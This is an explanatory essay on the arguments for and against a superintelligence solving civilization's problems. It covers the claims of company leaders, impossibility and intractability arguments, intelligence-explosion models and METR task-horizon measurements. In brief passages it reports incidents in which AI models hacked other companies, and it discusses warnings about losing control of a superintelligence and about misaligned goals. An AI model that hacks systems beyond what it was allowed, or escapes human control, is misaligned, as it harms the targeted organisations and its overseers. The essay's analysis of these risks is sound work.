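# Could a superintelligent machine solve civilization's problems? The arguments, and the objection that no evidence supports them

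## The claim, the objection and the four premises

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skill. Under this definition, it could run on one computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. Nobody has built one, but the heads of several large AI companies say that machines of this kind, or something close to them, are near. They expect these machines to lead to cures for most diseases, an end to mass poverty or a repaired climate.

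The optimistic claim is that a superintelligence could solve, or greatly help to solve, civilization's large technical and social problems. A common reply, the no-evidence objection, is that no evidence shows that anyone can build such a machine, or that it would do better than talented people. The disagreement already has practical consequences. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, describes an argument that society should accept worse climate change in the short term to develop a superintelligence, which would then undo the damage. Anyone who acts on that argument risks a great deal on the optimistic claim being true.

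### The claim from 2003 to 2026

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it is "hard to think of any problem" that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve, and named disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. He reasoned that a mind better at research than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, would soon develop whatever technologies people can already foresee, and that those technologies would remove the problems. Many of the solutions would depend on molecular manufacturing, the construction of objects molecule by molecule. His sentence about poverty and disease concerns a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology", so his claim depends on that technology too.

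Retellings often omit the words "or help", which make the claim much easier to defend, since even a pocket calculator helps with many problems. Bostrom argued only that there was no good reason to treat as negligible the chance of a superintelligence arriving within the lifetime of some people then alive. He did not claim to show that one can be built.

By 2024 the claim had moved from philosophy papers to the personal websites of chief executives. That September, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published an essay called "The Intelligence Age". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, quotes its main forecasts. Altman expects that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" will happen gradually and eventually be "commonplace". He says superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away, or longer. Morris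 converts 2,000 to 5,000 days into five and a half to just under fourteen years, which would put superintelligence's arrival between 2030 and 2038.

Altman's essay attributes all this to nearly limitless intelligence, which supplies the ideas, and abundant energy, which supplies "the ability to make them happen". Repairing the climate takes energy, but it also takes treaties and the consent of people who own coal plants, and his account includes neither. The technology writer M.G. Siegler pointed out that even the energy depends on governments being willing to help with power production. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) called the essay "long on enthusiasm but short on specifics" and described it as a forecast of prosperity so great that social and political problems would simply disappear.

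OpenAI stood by the claim, promising in *Introducing AI economy stories* (2025) that today's biggest problems in science, medicine, education and national defence "will in fact be solvable". A month later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", though he acknowledged that people still die of disease.

Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gives a more careful and far more detailed version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He hopes that within five to ten years of AI reaching a certain level, most diseases will be defeated, billions of people will be lifted out of poverty and liberal democracy will see a renaissance. He rejects the idea that a superior mind would transform the world in days. Intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", he writes, because experiments take time and institutions change slowly. He equally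 rejects the idea that better-than-human minds would add very little, and he admits he does not know whether the good outcome is realistic. The essay assumes that the technology will arrive reasonably soon and covers what would happen next, so it has little to persuade a reader who doubts that anyone can build it.

The most recent major statement is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which Mark Zuckerberg signed in August 2026. It develops a theme from *Personal Superintelligence* (Zuckerberg, 2025), that the technology should serve individuals instead of replacing them. Zuckerberg now writes that invention will be superintelligence's greatest contribution. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he expects AI to make that possible "much sooner".

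Meta promises less than Bostrom or Altman did in one respect. Zuckerberg denies that any technology can satisfy everyone's opposing interests and values at once, and concludes that there can be no single benevolent superintelligence. If he is right, no machine could settle to everyone's satisfaction the problems that exist because people want incompatible things. Zuckerberg also uses the word "superintelligence" more loosely than Bostrom, who had in mind something that could disarm a nuclear power. Zuckerberg's examples of progress towards "personal superintelligence" include an agent that monitors his sleep and one that plans recipes for baking with his daughter.

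Some researchers who take superintelligence seriously make more limited claims about what it could solve. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the challenges that a burst of AI-driven progress would create. An aligned superintelligence, one whose goals fit with people's, could deal with some of them. Others would arrive before the superintelligence did, and some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before it exists.

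### Superintelligence and powerful AI

Amodei avoids the word "superintelligence" and dislikes "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He uses "powerful AI" to mean a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including reading, writing, talking, using a mouse and keyboard, ordering materials and directing experiments. It completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

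A country of geniuses differs from Bostrom's superintelligence, which is a single mind far above the human range in every field. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual could, but they don't qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. Bostrom remarks that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A country of geniuses looks rather like a scientific community, so it might exist without any superintelligence.

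Powerful AI's advantages are its number of copies and their speed. One million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year, a huge addition to research even if no single thought went beyond what a Nobel laureate could manage. So a successful argument that minds cannot get much better than the best human minds would rule out superintelligence but leave the case for powerful AI mostly intact. Conversely, a datacenter full of Nobel-level researchers would not prove that anything vastly above them is possible.

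Amodei has become more confident about timing and more alarmed. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a follow-up essay in which he argued that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years. He described the country of geniuses as possibly "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

### How present AI systems work

The systems that prompt these forecasts are mostly large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which teaches it grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. They then refine it for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training. Often they give it problems, score its attempts automatically and adjust the numbers to make successful approaches more likely. To turn the model into an agent, they connect it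 to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and run it in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task. Many agents can work together on one job.

AI has progressed quickly. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, stated that no AI in the world could pass a first-grade reading test. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a February article on an international scientific assessment, reports that AI has recently improved most in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous work, but fails at simple tasks such as counting objects. As of December 2026, the leading models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. They still get some questions wrong that people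 find easy, especially questions about images. Parts of Amodei's description therefore fit existing systems, but none yet meets Bostrom's definition, which covers "practically every field".

### The argument in four premises

Proponents seldom set the optimistic claim out as an argument. Put into steps, it needs four premises.

1. Buildable: people can make a superintelligence. This requires that nothing in nature rules out such a machine and that some line of research leads to it.
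2. Better than the best humans: the machine would outperform the most talented people. This requires room above the top of the human range, in the fields where the problems lie.
3. Intelligence is the bottleneck: a shortage of intelligence is the factor that limits progress on the problems. This requires that they persist mainly because nobody has worked out what to do, and not for want of time, data, money or agreement.
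4. Solutions get carried out for people's benefit. This requires that whoever controls the machine, or the machine itself, both wants that result and has the means to bring it about.

If all four hold for a given problem, a superintelligence would solve it or go a long way towards doing so.

Bostrom's definition combines the premises about building the machine and about its superiority. If "superintelligence" means something that vastly outperforms the best humans, then anyone who builds one has by definition built something superior, and the second premise can't be disputed separately. It is more useful to ask whether engineers can make a machine that thinks competently across all fields, and then how much better than a gifted human it could become. Someone might well believe that engineers can build such a machine but that it could not become much better than a gifted human.

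Claiming that a superintelligent machine could *solve* a problem also requires more proof than claiming it could *help*. Intelligence alone can solve a problem only if nothing else is in short supply, but it can help if it is one of several things in short supply, which is true of nearly every problem people care about. The premises must also all be true of the same problem. Intelligence might be the bottleneck in developing a cancer drug but not in ending a border war, in which case the optimistic claim would be right only about the drug.

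### What the critics attack

The no-evidence objection is about the machine itself. Critics deny either that anyone has shown it can be built or that it would surpass talented people. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* raises both doubts, treating as extraordinary the claims that superintelligence is imminent and the claims about what it will be able to do. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a narrower objection. He argues that the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on growth assumptions without enough support. His argument counts against that route to superintelligence, but not against slow progress over many decades.

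Other critics accept, for the sake of argument, that the machine exists. The journalist Caitlin Johnstone (2026), in *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems*, replied to Zuckerberg that humanity has had the technology and resources to solve its major problems for generations. She argues that people with money and power prevent this, and that more intelligence won't make them less greedy. She thus denies that intelligence is the bottleneck, and her argument is clearly strong for several of her examples, such as extreme poverty and starvation sanctions. But her list leaves out diseases that nobody knows how to treat. Greed can explain why an existing medicine doesn't reach the poor, but it explains the lack of a cure for Alzheimer's disease much less well, because rich people get the disease too.

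Johnstone adds that the owners of a superintelligence would use it to grab more money and control, which challenges the premise about people's benefit. Bostrom shares this concern, warning in his 2003 paper that the creators might build the machine to serve only themselves. He also warns that well-meaning programmers might get its goals wrong, and gives the example of a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The optimistic claim therefore depended from the start on the machine having the right goals and serving more people than its creators.

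Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, warns that people could lose control of such a machine. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he cited recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked what makes Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He accepts that AI can help science, but wants the breakthroughs to come from tools that people can control. His worry only makes sense if the machine would be formidable, so evidence that it can be built would strengthen his case while weakening the no-evidence objection.

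Zuckerberg answers both worries by proposing to give everyone a superintelligent agent, so that the agents will check one another as competing interests do in a democracy. He adds that people will adopt only agents they trust, so once billions of people use them, the problem of aligning them with their users' interests will have been solved. This inference is weak, because people whose agents had served them well for years with recipes and legal letters would know something about how an agent behaves at that level of ability, but rather little about how a far more capable successor would behave.

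## Whether such a machine is possible at all

People can make a superintelligence only if nothing in nature rules one out. Whether one is possible is a separate question from when or how anyone might build it. Space travel, for example, was physically possible in the Bronze Age, although nobody then could have achieved it.

The main reason to think a superintelligence is possible is that brains exist. A human brain is a physical object that can do science, so at least one arrangement of matter produces intelligence. Unless brains contain something that no engineer could imitate, another arrangement should be able to do the same.

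Proponents point to how the brain evolved to argue that machines could go beyond human-level intelligence. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and extra intelligence has drawbacks. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Human brains could easily have stopped getting larger because the drawbacks came to outweigh the benefits, long before reaching any physical limit on intelligence.

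A machine would also escape some limits of biology. A computer doesn't have to fit in a skull and can be as large as a warehouse. Signals in an optical fibre travel more than a million times faster than nerve impulses, which reach roughly 120 metres per second at best. Anyone with suitable hardware can also copy a trained program, whereas a surgeon's experience is lost when she dies. These advantages don't guarantee better thinking, however. Elephants, for example, have much larger brains than people but aren't more intelligent.

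### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) states the argument's premises explicitly, so anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

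He has two arguments that AI is possible. The emulation argument is that the brain, like every other organ, is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. He argues that people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such an emulation would be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too.

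Evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, as Chalmers acknowledges. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth shows that it is possible, but is little evidence of how hard it was to evolve, because people would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved however rare such planets were.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. Even an emulation might lead to an extendible method if researchers ran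 many copies on fast hardware, or modified them. Chalmers bases the step from AI+ to AI++ on recursive self-improvement, in which each machine designs a better one.

An opponent could accept the argument for human-level AI but hold that humans happen to have the highest intelligence possible, or to be on a local peak from which no easy path leads higher. Chalmers finds this implausible, writing that it would be "surprising" if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. That seems right, but it is a judgement about likelihood. The argument from the brain supports human-level machines more firmly than it supports machines far beyond them.

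### Whether brains do something machines cannot

Several philosophers have denied that a machine could do what the brain does. J.R. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas thought people can see that such statements are true, and so surpass any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Hubert Dreyfus argued that people don't think by following symbolic rules.

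Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but he also replies that even if they succeed, the machine need not be a conventional computer. If neurons use some special quantum process, engineers could build a device that uses it too, so the objection would affect the choice of hardware.

John Searle and Ned Block object that a machine might behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That measure is enough for the optimistic claim, because a cancer drug would work equally well if the machine that designed it had no inner life.

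The remaining possibility is that a non-physical mind acts on the brain and that nobody could emulate or recreate it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that non-physical processes are needed to produce behaviour. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

### Landgrebe and Smith: no adequate mathematics

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the idea that different hardware would make such a machine possible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025; first published 2022), they argue that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons.

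1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and mind in software.
2. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. An emulation therefore needs a model that predicts how the brain behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system, and mathematics provides only partial and approximate models of complex systems.
4. So no computer can equal human intelligence, let alone exceed it.

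"Complex" has a technical meaning here. A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex, because explicit equations capture what it does. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a restatement from October 2026, lists marks of a complex system, including evolving over time, depending on context and never settling into equilibrium. It puts most weight on the absence of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long record of it has the same averages as many separate runs, so that past data are a fair sample of what will come. Coin tossing is ergodic, but a conversation isn't, because each remark depends on what the speakers intend and what they have already said.

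Machine learning works best when the training examples resemble the cases the system will handle later. If human behaviour has no stable distribution, nobody can collect a representative sample of it, and a faster computer won't help. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022) that overcoming this barrier would take a mathematical revolution "of greater significance than the invention of the calculus", which he doesn't expect soon.

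The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the argument conflates two claims, that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems and that no method for doing so could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim, and compare their result to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey existing mathematics and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, to which Rapaport responds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

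He also rejects the premise that engineers must emulate a human brain. There is no generic brain, so an exact emulation would have to copy a particular person's, and few AI researchers are trying to do that. Most want a system with abilities within or above the human range. Such a system doesn't have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard nobody applies to human drivers.

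Landgrebe and Smith's favourite comparison counts against their argument here, because it shows that a partial model can outperform people, which is all a superintelligence has to do. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they allow that a computer can partially emulate a mind, in the way that a forecast partially emulates the weather. But a forecasting program predicts tomorrow's rain better than anyone can by looking at the sky.

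Another argument against the possibility is that even an approximate model of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. This is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say on a given day, but much less of one for building a machine that thinks well. A model of a person could diverge from that person and still be intelligent, just as identical twins diverge from each other and both remain intelligent.

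*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a forum post about the book, objects that people have built the internet and the global economy without being able to model either. A commenter answers that this misses the point, since the book's claim is about the lack of representative data, however well people understand what they build. The commenter's version of the argument is better, but the progress of language models counts against it. Landgrebe and Smith, as quoted by Rapaport, thought it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data for a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They make mistakes, so one can still call them partial emulations, but they have improved a great deal without a new calculus.

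### Van Rooij and colleagues: a proof of intractability

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues use a theorem to argue that no one could produce a machine with a human-like mind by training it on human data in a realistic amount of time. They grant that thinking is a form of computation and that such a machine is possible in principle.

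Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, more than any computer could finish.

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who draws examples from a distribution *D* of situations paired with what people do in them. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves like a person. The conditions are generous. The data contain no errors, a suitable program certainly exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Success requires only that Ingenia has a non-negligible chance of finding a program *A* for which

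Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *n* measures the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour chosen at random would look human. *A* has to do better than random choice by the margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*.

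The proof that this is intractable works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem supplies inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given standard assumptions.

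Suppose a fast learning method for Ingenia's problem existed. One could give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating inputs as situations and labels as behaviours, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, one would know that the perfect program exists, and otherwise that it doesn't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which nobody can do, so the fast learning method can't exist.

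Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests and fails in rigorous ones. They argue that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a quick way of making the pieces and putting them together would be a quick way of making the whole.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) places the flaw in the step that supplies the data. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof tests it on any data that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players' moves obey the rules of chess), so a method could learn it well and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore shows that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists had known since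 the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics does not change, so the proof would also show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although programs have done so since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to separate dark images from bright ones.

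The underlying mistake is to assume that the case at hand is as hard as the worst case. A problem is intractable if no method solves all of its instances quickly, but many instances may still be easy. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. SAT is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but it becomes easy if each condition contains only two variables. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that results in complexity theory mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. Hard problems also get solved in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), from a blog on computational complexity, says AI and other advances have provided most of the benefits that would follow if every problem with quickly checkable answers were quickly solvable.

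A defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour might still contain unlearnable parts, because people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, whose outputs no learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do such calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out a secret key, every learner will fail, but that is hardly an interesting limit on AI. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour as a whole is tractable to learn, which remains an open question.

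In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from physics. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the standard assumptions of complexity theory are false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This makes it harder to believe that every route to a human-level mind is hopeless, but it doesn't refute the theorem, since evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour.

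### The no-free-lunch argument

Another objection concerns generality. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives the version for learning, which states that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when that error is averaged uniformly over every possible target.

Suppose a lamp has flashed green three times and a learner must predict whether the next flash will be green or red. If all sequences of colours are equally likely, green and red are equally likely to come next, so a learner that predicts green does no better than one that predicts red. To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, and it will do worse wherever that tendency is wrong.

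Some sceptics conclude that a superintelligence would have to gain abilities without any trade-offs. They compare it to an animal that hunts better than orcas, survives heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and multiplies faster than either. Natural selection has never produced such an animal, because what helps in one environment tends to hurt in another. They think intelligence is also an adaptation to particular problems, so a mind that improves at some will get worse at others, and specialists will always outcompete a generalist.

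The theorem does little to support this argument. It gives equal weight to every conceivable world, and in nearly all of them the past doesn't help predict the future. The actual world has stable laws and recurring patterns, so a learner suited to it can outperform another at almost everything people care about. This is why people can be better than lizards at a huge variety of tasks. Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function. Image-recognition networks, for example, work well because their design suits the structure of natural images.

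The looser principle, that abilities trade off against one another, is more plausible because every machine has finite resources. But trade-offs are unavoidable only for a system already using its resources as well as possible, and nobody has shown that humans are near that point. Software can also switch between specialized programs, whereas an orca has only one body. And the optimistic claim doesn't require a machine that is best at every conceivable problem. A collection of specialists in biology, chemistry and engineering would be enough to support much of it.

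### What each argument would rule out

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit claimed: that no computer could do the task, that it would take too long, that the model couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data, that the model couldn't represent it, or that the task isn't computation. He finds that surprisingly many are about learning, and that even those precise enough to state mathematically are far from proven. For superintelligence, it also matters how much an argument would rule out if it were correct.

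| Argument | What it would rule out | Would it exclude too much? |
|---|---|---|
| A non-physical mind does essential work | Human-level machines, and so superintelligence, if nobody can recreate that work | No |
| Lucas and Penrose on algorithms | Conventional computers that match human reasoning | No, but other hardware might succeed |
| Searle and Block on understanding | Machines with minds like ours | No, but superintelligent behaviour remains possible |
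| Landgrebe and Smith on emulation | Exact software copies of human minds | No, but a different kind of mind remains possible |
| Landgrebe and Smith on acting in a complex world | Anything that must rely on partial models | Yes, humans rely on them too |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Learning human-like behaviour from data in a practical time | Yes, the proof applies equally to existing image classifiers |
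| No free lunch, taken as a ban on general superiority | Any mind that is better than another across the board | Yes, humans would be no better than lizards |

To rule out superintelligence without also ruling out human intelligence, an argument has to identify something brains can do that no machine could, or show that the upper limit on intelligence is close to the human level. A non-physical mind would be an example of the first, if there were good evidence for one. Of the arguments here, the trade-off principle comes closest to showing the second, but it doesn't establish where the limit is.

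## Whether present methods lead there

Even if nothing rules out a superintelligence, someone still has to find a way to build one. The leading AI companies plan to keep improving their language models while giving the models more of the research, until AI does most of the work of improving AI. Chalmers's argument relies on this loop, called recursive self-improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s, but researchers have only recently been able to measure whether the loop has started.

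### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I.J. Good considered a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

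The argument shows that such a machine could improve on itself, but not that the improvements would be large or would continue. If the first round made it 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, it would never be more than about 21% better than at the start.

A simple growth model shows what an explosion requires:

dI/dt = k·I^r

Here *I* is the machine's ability at AI research, and dI/dt is how fast that ability grows. The constant *k* sets the pace, and *r* describes how strongly greater ability speeds up further progress. Each doubling of *I* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before it, so doublings take longer and longer if *r* is below 1, take the same time if *r* is 1, and get faster if *r* is above 1.

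| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Time to become about 1,000 times better, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years |

When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite ability on a finite date (two years after the start, in the last row). Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before then, but it can't be used to predict whether that would happen just above the human level or far above it. When *r* is below 1, progress slows in percentage terms but never stops, so a low *r* would rule out an explosion but not a superintelligence that arrives late.

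Two opposing effects determine *r*. A more able machine gets more research done, which raises *r*, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find, which would lower it. The model has two weaknesses. It leaves out the chips on which researchers run experiments, and it assumes that intelligence has an agreed unit of measurement. If an AI system gains ten points on a test each time its developers use ten times as much computing power, its progress looks slow when measured in points but explosive when measured in computing power. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

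### Thorstad: improvements get harder to find

Thorstad doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They found that keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that programs for tasks such as chess have needed exponentially more computing power to make steady gains.

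Proponents can accept the chip figures and still expect an explosion. The number of researchers grew 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly a millionfold. If research effort had grown anywhere near as fast as the transistor count, it would have easily outpaced the rising difficulty. In recursive self-improvement, the product is research ability itself, so effort might well grow as fast as the product, and *r* would then be above 1.

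This reply works only if more research ability leads to much more research, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks gives a reason to doubt that. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. AI researchers often can't tell in advance which change to a model will help, so they have to run experiments, which require chips.

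Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", add that more research doesn't always produce more progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. They expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts a rapid takeoff, replies that its own model contains no such moment either, and that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast. This doesn't address the possibility that automated researchers would herd around the same few ideas, which the group concedes could happen.

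### Newport: many innovations are missing

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence or whether one is possible. If it is, he says, "many, many key technical innovations" are still missing, and making language models larger won't be nearly enough. In his view, AI companies avoid this difficulty by saying their models will work out the rest, which he calls a trope that futurists have repeated since Good's paper.

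Newport may be right that scaling isn't enough, but the companies' plan doesn't depend on scaling alone. If models become good at AI research, they could look for the missing innovations themselves. The age of Good's idea isn't evidence against it, since Good had no machine that could do research and so couldn't test it. Newport doesn't name the missing innovations, which makes it hard to judge how far away they are.

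In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) is more cautiously sceptical. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people do, but he doubts that self-improvement will be as fast, or its products as powerful, as enthusiasts expect. He thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge the speed and scale of AI progress but not its direction, and that none of them is decisive.

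Newport's objection suggests testing whether AI systems can find new methods, and not only carry out the research that people give them. They need this ability for the loop to supply what is missing.

### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model would complete half the time. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans took, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

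GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

According to Williams, the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that several measures of AI capability sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, though it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The horizon estimates seem fairly robust. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new estimates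 mostly fell within the old margins of error.

But those margins have become very wide for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 5.3 to 66 hours. There are too few very long tasks to tell strong models apart, and METR warned in 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

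METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal that a computer can check. The human times come from people who know as little about the project as a new employee would. AI does worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models are weaker where a task calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical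 arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check, but can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of task length with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmark by only 15 to 20 months, since 33 is about five doublings and each takes three to four months. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If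 that continues, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to when AI can run a research programme.

Even perfectly accurate time horizons couldn't show that a machine is superintelligent. The scale consists of tasks that people have finished, or that experts think people could finish in a certain time, so it excludes problems that no human could solve.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

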